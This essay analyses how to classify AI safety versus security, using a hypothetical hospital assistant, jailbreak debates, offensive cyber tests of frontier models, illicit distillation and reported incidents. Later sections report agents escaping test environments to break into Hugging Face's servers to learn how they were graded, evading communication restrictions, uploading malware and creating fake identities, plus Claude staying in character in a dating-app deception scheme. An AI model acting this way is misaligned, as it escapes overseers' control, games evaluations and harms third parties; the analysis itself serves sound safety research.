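Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, reports a similar distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. They define safety as concerning the system's harmful effects on its environment, and security as concerning the environment's harmful effects on the system, whether or not anyone intends them. A power cut that harms a hospital's server would therefore be a security problem for Bloomfield and Rushby, but not for Qi and colleagues, whose definition of security also requires malicious intent.

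The best argument for classifying by direction is that it can separate the steps of an incident. Suppose a stranger edits the drug list and a nurse then gives a patient the wrong dose. Anyone who classifies by intent has to call the whole incident an attack. Qi and colleagues would instead call the edit a security failure and the injury a safety failure that followed from it. This distinction is useful to the hospital because different people investigate how the stranger got in and treat the patient.

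Zhao points out that safety features can also weaken security by giving attackers new ways in, such as a password for emergency maintenance. A hospital that adds one so that engineers can repair a machine quickly makes accidents less dangerous but also makes it easier to break in.

Direction also affects what a researcher studies. Someone working on safety starts from the damage to people and society, and often needs to know how an organisation works to study it. Someone working on security can study whether an attacker can break a particular protection, even if breaking it does little damage today. Qi and colleagues defend jailbreak research partly on these grounds, since the damage is likely to grow as models become more capable.

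This criterion's main weakness is that the answer depends on what counts as the system. In the hospital's case, the system could be the model alone, the assistant with its document store and email access, or the whole hospital including its staff. A wrong dose from the assistant harms somebody outside it, but if the system is the whole hospital, the patient and the nurse are both inside.

### Chance or an opponent

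The third criterion is mathematical. Qi and colleagues describe many safety problems as attempts to minimise the average loss over a fairly stable distribution of situations, and security problems as attempts to minimise the worst loss that an adversary can cause. Let θ stand for the developer's choices, including the model's weights, and let L be the loss, such as the cost of a wrong answer. The two problems are then

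- safety: min E[L(θ, x)], where x is a situation drawn at random from the ordinary distribution D
- security: min max L(θ, a), where a is whichever attack in the set A does the most damage.

In both problems, the developer picks θ to minimize the result. E means the average, so the safety problem weights each situation by how often it occurs. Frequency doesn't matter in the security problem, because the attacker decides which situation occurs.

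Suppose that the hospital has to choose between two versions of its assistant.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often it goes wrong | 1 question in 100 | 1 question in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of each mistake | $50 | $100,000 |
| Average loss per question | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Worst loss from one question | $50 | $100,000 |

If only doctors and nurses use the assistant and they ask ordinary questions, version 2 is better. If an attacker can choose the question, version 1 is better, because the attacker would ask version 2 the question that costs $100,000.

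Qi and colleagues make the same point about a failure that happens by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls what triggers it might cause every time. The one-in-a-million figure measures how often people happen to ask the question that triggers the failure, not how the assistant behaves once someone asks it. At 1,000 questions a day, the hospital would wait nearly three years on average for the failure to happen by accident. An attacker who knows the question can cause it immediately and repeatedly. Even an attacker who doesn't know the question, but has a copy of the model, could try 3 million random questions in private and have about a 95% chance of finding a failure.

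Another chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book has an example from aviation. Heinz Wipf, an air navigation consultant, discusses ambulance helicopters that navigate by satellite signals alone in poor visibility. Losing the signal is most dangerous during takeoff and landing, which Wipf says typically take 10 and 30 seconds in a flight of nearly 56 minutes. If a random fault is equally likely at any moment, it has only about a 1% chance of happening in those 40 seconds.

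Someone with a jammer on the ground can wait to use it until the helicopter is landing. The jammer also works better then, because the signal power reaching the helicopter falls with the square of the distance. Wipf puts the helicopter's height at about 20 metres while landing and 2,000 metres in cruise, so a jammer directly below would reach it with about 10,000 times as much power during landing. The operator could learn very little about this risk from records of past faults.

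Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers, two safety researchers, draw a similar contrast in the same book. Safety managers can learn from statistics because accidents repeat, but attackers keep inventing new methods, so countering them requires other tools, such as game theory.

This criterion explains why a protection can do well in one test and badly in another. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on nearly everything that ordinary users type and still fail against someone who keeps rephrasing. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, since a protection that fails against an attacker can still reduce accidents. The two aims can also conflict. Training a model on hostile inputs is a common way to make it resist them, but it can lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The prompt injection filter PIGuard had a similar drawback.

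However, the criterion defines "safety" and "security" rather loosely. Safety engineers also think about worst cases, and Leveson's definition of a hazard includes the worst conditions that the system might meet. Security teams routinely use averages, for example to work out how many false alarms their analysts can review. The worst case also depends on the set A. If A includes every conceivable attack, no design is good enough, so the team first has to write a threat model that limits what the attacker can do.

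### Who decides what is acceptable

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, adds who sets the standard as a criterion, which the others leave out. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. In computing, by contrast, a system's owner writes the security policy, which divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. If the hospital's policy allows one wrong dose in 100 and the assistant gets one in 200 wrong, the assistant has stayed within the policy, but few patients would call it safe.

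Singhal concludes that much of what AI developers call safety is closer to security, because the developers write the limits that their own models must not cross. This is a fair criticism of a developer that treats compliance with its own limits as proof of safety. It is less convincing as a general distinction, because society can write security policies too, as it does for hospitals through laws on patient records. Singhal accepts that these contrasts are not fixed borders between the two disciplines.

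The guide also makes it harder to separate safety from security by intent, because it expects designers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse arising from predictable human behaviour. A hospital following the guide couldn't exclude a wrong dose from its safety analysis just because a nurse had used the assistant in a way its instructions didn't cover.

### The four hospital events

The table below classifies the hospital's events by intent, direction and form. For direction, "the system" means the LLM in each event. Event C has separate rows for the accidental leak and the deliberate extraction.

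| Event | Intent | Direction | Form of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a criminal uses an LLM to write phishing emails | Security | Safety | Security |
| B: an LLM reads logs for signs of a break-in | Security | Safety, if the LLM misses something | Security for hidden intruders, safety for routine false alarms |
| C: a nurse gets a telephone number by accident | Safety | Unclear | Safety |
| C: an outsider extracts the number | Security | Security | Security |
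| D: the assistant states a wrong dose | Safety | Safety | Safety |

The clearest disagreement is over event A. The criminal means to do harm and will change the emails if a filter blocks them, so it is a security problem by both intent and form. But the LLM is not harmed. It helps harm the hospital, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by a safety problem. They also write that malicious use directly opposes the aim of AI safety.

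Lin and colleagues classify intentional misuse of chatbots, including their use to write malicious code, as a security concern. Their formal definition of AI security doesn't quite support this, because it covers attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms and operations. A criminal who asks a model to write an email to a hospital attacks none of these if the model simply complies. The definition applies only if the criminal first has to break the model's safeguards, although the hospital receives the same email in both cases.

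A table in Wipf's chapter sorts cases by whether the attacker and the victim are each part of the system or part of its environment. Wipf classes harm from the system to its environment as safety and harm from the environment to the system as security, and leaves the other two combinations blank. For the LLM's developer, event A falls into one of these blanks, because the criminal and the hospital are both outside the model. For the hospital, the system is its own network, so a criminal trying to get in from outside is plainly a matter of security.

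The developer and the hospital can therefore agree on the facts of event A but use different words for it, because the developer is dealing with a product that helped somebody do harm, while the hospital has to keep an intruder out.

Event B also falls partly under security and partly under safety, for a similar reason. The break-in that the team fears would be deliberate, but if the LLM misses it, the model's own error has exposed the hospital to harm. Missed break-ins and false alarms also pose different problems, because an intruder can change tactics to avoid detection, while nightly backups don't adapt to the model. An average rate can therefore describe the false alarms that backups cause.

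In the nurse's version of event C, the direction of the harm is unclear. The training data has lost its confidentiality, which Qi and colleagues treat as something security should protect, but they have in mind an attacker who extracts the data. The person harmed is the patient, who is outside the model. In the outsider's version, an adversary takes data from the system, and all three criteria give the same classification.

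All three criteria also put event D in the same category, safety, though specialists argue about whether to call it a security concern. Anyone who calls it one must be using "security" broadly enough to include safety.

### Languages with one word for both

Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that many languages have a single word for safety and security. Qi and colleagues mention *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian, and warn that countries negotiating about "AI safety" may be talking about different things.

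French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but their use varies. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) describes English as more precise, because French writers sometimes have to qualify *sécurité* to make their meaning clear. A French announcement of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book uses *sécurité* for safety in hazardous industries and *sûreté* for security. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* also uses *sûreté* for protection against malicious acts, except in the term for nuclear safety, so the word's meaning depends on the industry.

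Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* is already a common word for the protection of people and buildings. Laws and standards would keep their official names. Zhao argues that without a separate word for security, reviewers can miss a check. For example, the makers of a self-driving car might claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, even though an attacker could install a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who have only the word *anquan* may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask how the car verifies its updates.

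This is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't show that Chinese reviewers miss more attacks than others. English has separate words for safety and security, and English-speaking specialists still disagree about event A, so a second word helps only if the people using it agree on where the line is.

### Whether one word includes the other

Some researchers treat safety as the wider term. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), who placed many AI security problems within AI safety. Blokland and Reniers treat security as the subset of safety that covers intentional harm. Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, whatever its cause. The argument for these definitions is that people want protection from the loss itself. For example, a patient given the wrong dose needs the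 same treatment whether the cause was a typing error or a break-in.

Lin and colleagues give a historical reason for the broad meaning of "AI safety". From the mid-2000s, researchers used the term mainly to mean protecting humanity from powerful future systems. For that purpose, it mattered less whether harm came from a flaw in the system or from misuse, and parts of the field kept the broad meaning as more kinds of harm appeared.

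Lin and colleagues noted that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as a safety matter, and the 2026 edition does the same. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. By these definitions, event A is a safety problem, and it is also a security problem only if the criminal interferes with the model. Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem rather than a safety problem.

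Even here, safety doesn't include all of security. If someone steals a model's weights and never uses them, the theft is a security failure, but it may cause none of the harm covered by the definition of safety. The 2026 edition is also narrower than its glossary might suggest. It focuses on emerging risks from the most capable systems and leaves out privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, so event C is mostly outside its scope.

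*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the AI literature has changed the meaning of "safety", an established engineering term. In engineering, safety always concerns a particular use, and there is no standard way to assess "general" safety. This is a reasonable objection to calling a model safe before anyone has decided how to use it. A model that gets one number in 1,000 wrong might be fine for writing quiz questions but unacceptable for stating doses. The objection is weaker against treating malicious misuse as a safety problem, since engineers such as Leveson also define safety broadly enough to cover attacks.

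Other specialists treat security as the wider term. Qi and colleagues cite Thacker (2023) for one such definition from the security community. The systems engineers Winstead, Chan and Willett define security almost as broadly, including unintended losses. A practical reason for this view is that attackers can exploit ordinary flaws, such as the package names that coding assistants invent. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker can use a model's predictable biases for targeted disinformation. But some flaws can cause harm without being useful to an attacker, such as a wrong dose that injures a patient.

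### Separating alignment from system safety

Qi and colleagues report that Khlaaf (2023) divides the subject into alignment, system safety and security. Alignment concerns whether a model behaves as people intend. System safety concerns whether the whole system, including the model, software, staff and procedures, keeps the risk of harm tolerable.

Event D shows why the division might be useful. Suppose the drug list is out of date and the assistant repeats a dose from it, as the hospital told it to. The patient gets the wrong dose even though the model did what everyone wanted. Retraining the model wouldn't help, but requiring a pharmacist to review the list every week might. In another hospital, the model might often ignore its instructions, but a pharmacist checks every dose before anyone uses it. That model would be poorly aligned, but the system could still be fairly safe.

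Leveson points out that in engineering generally, an accident can happen even when every component meets its requirements. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* likewise argues that engineers can design safety only into whole systems, not into a model alone.

Two company frameworks use "safety" mainly for the behaviour of AI systems. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines AI safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values, and AI security as protection of the system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, counts offensive content, bias and invented facts as safety problems, and adversarial threats and misuse as security problems. A hospital that bought an assistant with good results on such safety measures would know something about the model, but not whether the hospital's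 drug list was current or whether its nurses checked the answers.

Khlaaf's division therefore better shows where a repair is needed, but it doesn't settle how to classify event A. A model that writes a phishing email has done what its user intended but something its developer probably did not intend, so people first have to agree on whose intentions set the standard for alignment.

### Stating both aims

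Qi and colleagues ask people who manage AI risks to state their safety aims and security aims explicitly, but don't think everyone has to define the two terms the same way. They worry that academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, believing these will cover attacks, while officials who use the term more narrowly write rules only about accidents.

Qi and colleagues have some evidence that an aim can be overlooked if it isn't stated. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to follow a risk-management framework when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they explicitly considered cybersecurity. Congress made cybersecurity a legal requirement for such devices in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched the technical report on one LLM and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about the security of AI. The word count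 is weaker evidence than the history of medical devices, because a developer can discuss attacks without using the word "security".

The hospital could follow this advice by setting two requirements for its assistant. The first might limit how often the assistant states a wrong dose in ordinary use, which the hospital could check on a large random sample of staff questions. The second might be that an outsider who can only send emails must not be able to extract patient letters, which the hospital could test by paying skilled people to try. The hospital would need both tests, because a random sample will probably contain no attacks, and a team of attackers won't find out how often the assistant is wrong in ordinary use. Neither requirement would stop the criminal in event A, who uses a different model.

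## Cases that fit the classification badly

In events A, B and C, it is fairly easy to tell whether the LLM is the attacker's tool, the defender's tool or the source of a leak. Some other cases plausibly fit under two headings, and a few fit under none. People who classify such a case differently often agree about what the model did but disagree about something else, such as whether its user had permission.

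### Jailbreaks: a broken guardrail or misuse?

Suppose a student jailbreaks a public chatbot and gets it to explain how to build a bomb. The explanation is vague and partly wrong, and the student never uses it. Critics of jailbreak research use examples like this to argue that jailbreaks pose no practical danger. Qi and colleagues reply that a guardrail, a protection meant to stop a model from producing certain output, is a critical property of the system. Breaking it is therefore a security failure even if the output is useless.

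The critics have a good reason to fix some jailbreaks before others, but little reason to deny that a harmless jailbreak is a failure. If the lock on a hospital's drug cupboard opens with any key, the lock is faulty even while the cupboard is empty, and the hospital would want to know before filling it. However, breaking a guardrail hardly matters if the guardrail protects nothing. If a developer trained its chatbot never to joke about the company's logo, a user who got it to make such a joke would have broken a guardrail, but few people would call that a security failure. Whether a jailbreak counts as a security failure therefore depends partly on the harm the guardrail exists to prevent, even when that particular jailbreak does no harm.

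The critics' factual claim has also weakened since Qi and colleagues discussed it in 2024. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. The safeguards on those models therefore restrict a dangerous ability. But AISI did not have to get past them, so its results don't show that a jailbreak would give a criminal the same help.

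Surveys also differ on where to put jailbreaks. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) groups them with prompt injection and puts misuse by malicious actors in a separate category. This is sensible, because whether someone breaks a guardrail is independent of whether they intend harm.

| | The user breaks a guardrail | The user breaks no guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The user means harm | A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a break-in | A criminal asks for an ordinary-looking email and uses it for phishing |
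| The user means no harm | The student gets a useless explanation | A nurse drafts a letter |

The student's case is only an internal vulnerability, because the input changed how the system behaves. The phishing email is only offensive misuse, and the criminal's jailbreak belongs under both headings.

Misuse without a jailbreak is common enough to matter. Li and Fung cite a study in which several chatbots wrote phishing emails and copied the websites of well-known brands, often without an elaborate jailbreak. Anthropic describes a company in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The company advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages. The instructions it gave Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor how the company made money was visible in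 a single conversation. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. Better refusals might have stopped those few, but stopping the rest required information about the company that wasn't in the conversations.

Changes to models with published weights are harder to classify. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it until it no longer refuses anything has removed a guardrail, but only from their own copy. If the licence allows this, it is hard to call the change an attack. The change becomes part of an offensive misuse if they then use the copy to harm somebody.

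### Finding flaws in software

The two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a network that AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, has no deliberately planted weak points. The models started on a computer connected to the network, but had no login to the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division.

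Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high against a network with no deliberate weakness.

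The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's own caveats. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into internet-facing computers. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. The result therefore doesn't directly show how the models would perform against a real network. A hospital's old machines would probably make it easier to break into than Zero Energy, while an alert security team would make it harder.

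Tests on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra met the attack objectives in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for an LLM.

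The same AI capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that finding flaws efficiently helps software developers, but that malicious actors will also be able to exploit what the models find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response.

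OpenAI rates its models by capability. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This rating is useful for deciding how much protection a model needs, but it can't be used to distinguish offensive misuse from defensive use because its definition doesn't include who is using the model.

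Authorization helps distinguish security testing from offensive misuse, as when researchers had ChatGPT write security tests for vulnerable applications. AISI attacked a network it owned, so it harmed nobody else's assets. A criminal whose agent ran the same commands on a hospital's network would be committing offensive misuse.

Permission is harder to apply when the flaw is in a mathematical design. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a NIST selection process. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had estimated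 that recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, which employs some of HAWK's developers, presents the finding as a sign of both the promise of AI and the difficulty of securing systems for the future. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST publishes candidates so that people can look for flaws in them. The work was defensive because it revealed the weakness before anyone relied on the design.

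Nobody needs permission to study a published algorithm. A criminal could have done the same calculations as Anthropic, kept the result secret, and waited for banks to adopt HAWK. No owner could have refused permission, because there was no system to break into yet. The criminal and Anthropic would differ only in what they planned to do with the flaw, so the headings depend on purpose as well as authorization.

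Anthropic's September report mentions an intruder who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the intruder had also broken into and extorted. Reporting a flaw under a company's reward scheme is authorized and helpful to the company, while extortion is neither. The acts should therefore be classified separately, rather than by whether the person was a defender or an attacker.

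### Verified access for defenders

A model's developer usually can't tell from a request whether the user has permission, because the hospital's security team and an intruder might type the same words. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after finding researchers who used Claude to study toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Classifiers, which label requests and block some of them, can't reliably tell a user's intent in such technical work. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, and said other developers had taken similar steps.

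The same reasoning supports giving verified security teams wider access to models that find flaws. If the developer refused every request that could help an intruder, it would also refuse much of what the hospital needs, but allowing them all would help the intruder. Checking who the users are lets the developer treat the two differently.

Verifying someone's identity does not establish that they may test a particular system, because permission depends on both the person and the system. An employee of a security company may have permission to test a hospital's network this week but not anyone else's. A verification programme could reduce this problem by asking for proof that the owner has agreed to the test, or by limiting the AI agent to the owner's network addresses.

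Criminals can also steal a verified user's access. Members of the ShinyHunters crime group used one victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that key had come with wider access, the thieves would have had it too. Anthropic therefore wants providers to keep some records of how people use such models, so they can detect misuse. A hospital may reasonably hesitate, because the records would include a list of its own weaknesses.

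Verification also disadvantages defenders who have trouble proving who they are, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. Another difficult case is someone who probes the hospital's website without permission because they want to warn it about a flaw. This person doesn't want to harm the hospital, so the definition of offensive misuse doesn't apply, but the probing is still unauthorized. A developer would have good reason to refuse to help, even if the person is telling the truth.

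### Private data that nobody asked for

A language model might give a nurse Mrs Okafor's telephone number in answer to a question about something else. This looks like a security failure because the model discloses confidential information, but it also looks like a safety failure because there is no attacker.

It helps to ask whether the nurse was entitled to the number. A nurse who looks after Mrs Okafor could have found it in the patient database, but one who works on another ward may have no right to see her record. The hospital can usually answer this question much more easily than one about intent, because it has a list of who may see which records.

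In both versions the number is in the model's weights, and the next person to get it might be a stranger. The internal vulnerability exists before anyone sees the number, so the hospital should fix it even if the first recipient was entitled to the number. Entitlement matters for deciding whether a breach has already happened.

The model might instead make up ten digits that happen to be a stranger's telephone number. The number didn't come from the training letters, so no stored data has leaked. This is an ordinary error, like the wrong dose in event D. But it can indirectly cause a disclosure if the nurse rings the number and starts talking to the stranger about Mrs Okafor's test results.

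Most published evidence on memorized data comes from researchers who were trying to extract it, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users receive such data by accident. Accidents could still be frequent in a busy hospital, because hundreds of nurses drafting letters may send the model as many prompts as one persistent outsider. But the outsider can choose the prompts most likely to extract the data, while most of the nurses' prompts will have nothing to do with Mrs Okafor.

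Anthropic's September report describes a leak that did not involve memorization, in which Anthropic itself received data it had not asked for. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did the same with some users of coding tools. The forwarded requests included working credentials for a Russian government database and data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in the city of Chengdu.

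The role headings fit this leak badly. Fixing a flaw in Kimi would not have stopped it, because Moonshot forwarded the requests on purpose, and nobody attacked the customers to pass their secrets to Anthropic. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told the customers. If they had not agreed to the disclosure, it was unauthorized and therefore a security concern even under a narrow definition, although the answer to every question about the model's role is no. A hospital that bought a cheap service to draft its letters could be exposed in the same way, and testing the model for memorized data would not reveal the leak.

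### Training a rival on another model's answers

Moonshot also kept some of these exchanges to train its own models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to give a high probability to each token of those answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher's training took. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and it is acceptable when the teacher's owner agrees.

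Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorization. Since February 2026 it has identified campaigns by seven Chinese developers and given totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, assuming that the figures for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all 92 days from May to July.

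| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The totals also include more than the answers that went into a student model's training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic competes with all these companies and says it is the victim, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the accounts. But it could observe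 the traffic directly, and it claims high confidence in the attributions.

There is a good argument for calling this offensive misuse, because the developers deliberately used an LLM and harmed someone else's asset, the commercial value of Claude's abilities. The case is unusual because the LLM is both the tool and the source of the asset, whereas in event A the criminal uses a model to get at something separate from it, the hospital's passwords.

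This could also be called an internal vulnerability, because something valuable left the model through its answers. But the model is meant to answer questions, no single answer is a leak, and a programmer could not remove the weakness without making the product useless. The argument is much stronger for the model's detailed reasoning. Anthropic tries to hide this reasoning from users by showing them only a summary, and several of the developers found ways to recover it in full, so the heading fits well.

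As with phishing, it is easier to sort the steps one by one.

- Opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards is fraud, and would be fraud if the accounts were for a music service. Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and moved to another when Anthropic banned it.
- Recovering the hidden reasoning exploits an internal vulnerability.
- Training a rival model on the answers is offensive misuse if the owner's loss counts as harm to an asset.

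The training step is the most doubtful, because it may be only a commercial dispute. Suppose a company pays for Claude under its own name and breaks its contract by training a rival model on the answers. It was entitled to receive those answers, and it didn't break into anyone's system. Anthropic's definition excludes this company because its campaign isn't covert. SenseTime falls somewhere in between. It bought some of its transcripts from outside vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services, so it didn't need to query Claude for those transcripts.

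Anthropic also argues that distillation is a security matter because a student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Its research found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the saved answers contain little about those subjects. This concern is serious, but it doesn't depend on the lack of authorization, which is a reason to call the campaigns attacks on Anthropic. A developer that distilled its own model and published the result without safeguards would create the same danger to the public.

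### Agents that attack without a human attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), OpenAI was evaluating hundreds of agents, which gained access to the internet and broke into the servers to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Investigators later found other incidents, including agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and an attempt to upload malicious software to a public software repository.

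The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed in July that its models had got out of a test environment and into outside companies' servers, which it blamed on human error involving a partner. AISI then reported that agents in its own tests had created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Gazette that the companies' explanations were plausible but that the public could not fully verify them. Some security researchers suspect that companies make such announcements partly to show off how advanced their models are.

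OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers without permission. For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary break-in, and it needed to find out how they got in and what they took. The LLM's role is harder to classify. This was not offensive misuse, because OpenAI did not use the agents to harm Hugging Face. It was not defensive use either, because the agents were not protecting anything. No outsider had changed how they behaved, as happens in prompt injection. The closest category is an internal vulnerability, since the test environment failed to contain the agents, but that describes OpenAI's weakness and leaves out the attack on Hugging Face.

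Li and Fung's 2025 survey has a category that fits the Hugging Face incident more closely. It lists "intrinsic risks" from autonomous agents, which include goals that differ from what the user intended, deception, attempts at self-preservation, and hidden aims that survive safety training. Its other categories are prompt injection and jailbreaks, other hostile inputs and poisoned data, and malicious use. The survey had identified the general problem before the incident happened.

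The category has two weaknesses as a heading for this incident. First, it depends on what happens inside the model, whereas the other three depend on what an attacker does. An investigator can much more easily establish that an agent entered a server without permission than determine whether it had a hidden aim. Second, the category overlaps with another one. Li and Fung cite a study of "sleeper agents", models that behave deceptively when a trigger appears, both as an example of a backdoor and in their account of hidden aims that survive safety training. If a person planted the backdoor, the risk came from a human attacker and is hardly intrinsic to the agent.

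Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between two communities that interpreted the incidents differently. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents became more capable, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that this is "primarily a security story" and that OpenAI's protections were inadequate. They also argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

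Unlike practitioners who think old security methods are enough, they consider controlling agents an unsolved problem that will need more research as agents improve. They share the safety researchers' sense of urgency but expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic and would rather defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks.

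This position is convincing for the Hugging Face incident, because a hospital or a software company can add a missing control long before anyone knows how to guarantee an agent's goals. It is less certain for future agents. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that these agents were bad at hiding their traces, but a more capable agent might be better at it. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and the case for relying on control is weaker if companies often fail to use the controls they have.

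### Whether to add the model as an actor

One could add a further role to the list, in which the model is the actor rather than a tool or a target. The main argument for this is practical. The victim of such an attack gains little by looking for a criminal's motive, and the company running the agents has to limit and monitor its own systems rather than keep outsiders away. There is also evidence of such behaviour beyond the Hugging Face incident. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the components that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

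The main objection is that the word "actor" could shift responsibility from the company to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and in a later essay they say AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. The objection is a good reason to name the heading carefully, but it doesn't show that the heading is unnecessary. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite that nobody ordered, and it is still useful to distinguish that bite from one the owner commanded.

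A second difficulty is deciding which cases belong under the heading. It should not cover every attack in which agents do most of the work. Agents did nearly all the work when ShinyHunters took thousands of access tokens, but people had set out to steal data. The heading should not cover every unintended harm either, because that would include the wrong-dose case. We can tell these cases apart by asking two questions.

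| Case | Did a person direct the harmful act? | Was the act unauthorized? | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents steal tokens for ShinyHunters | Yes | Yes | Offensive misuse |
| The hospital's assistant sends letters to an outsider whose email told it to | Yes, the outsider | Yes | Internal vulnerability |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Model as actor |
| The assistant states a wrong dose | No | No | None |

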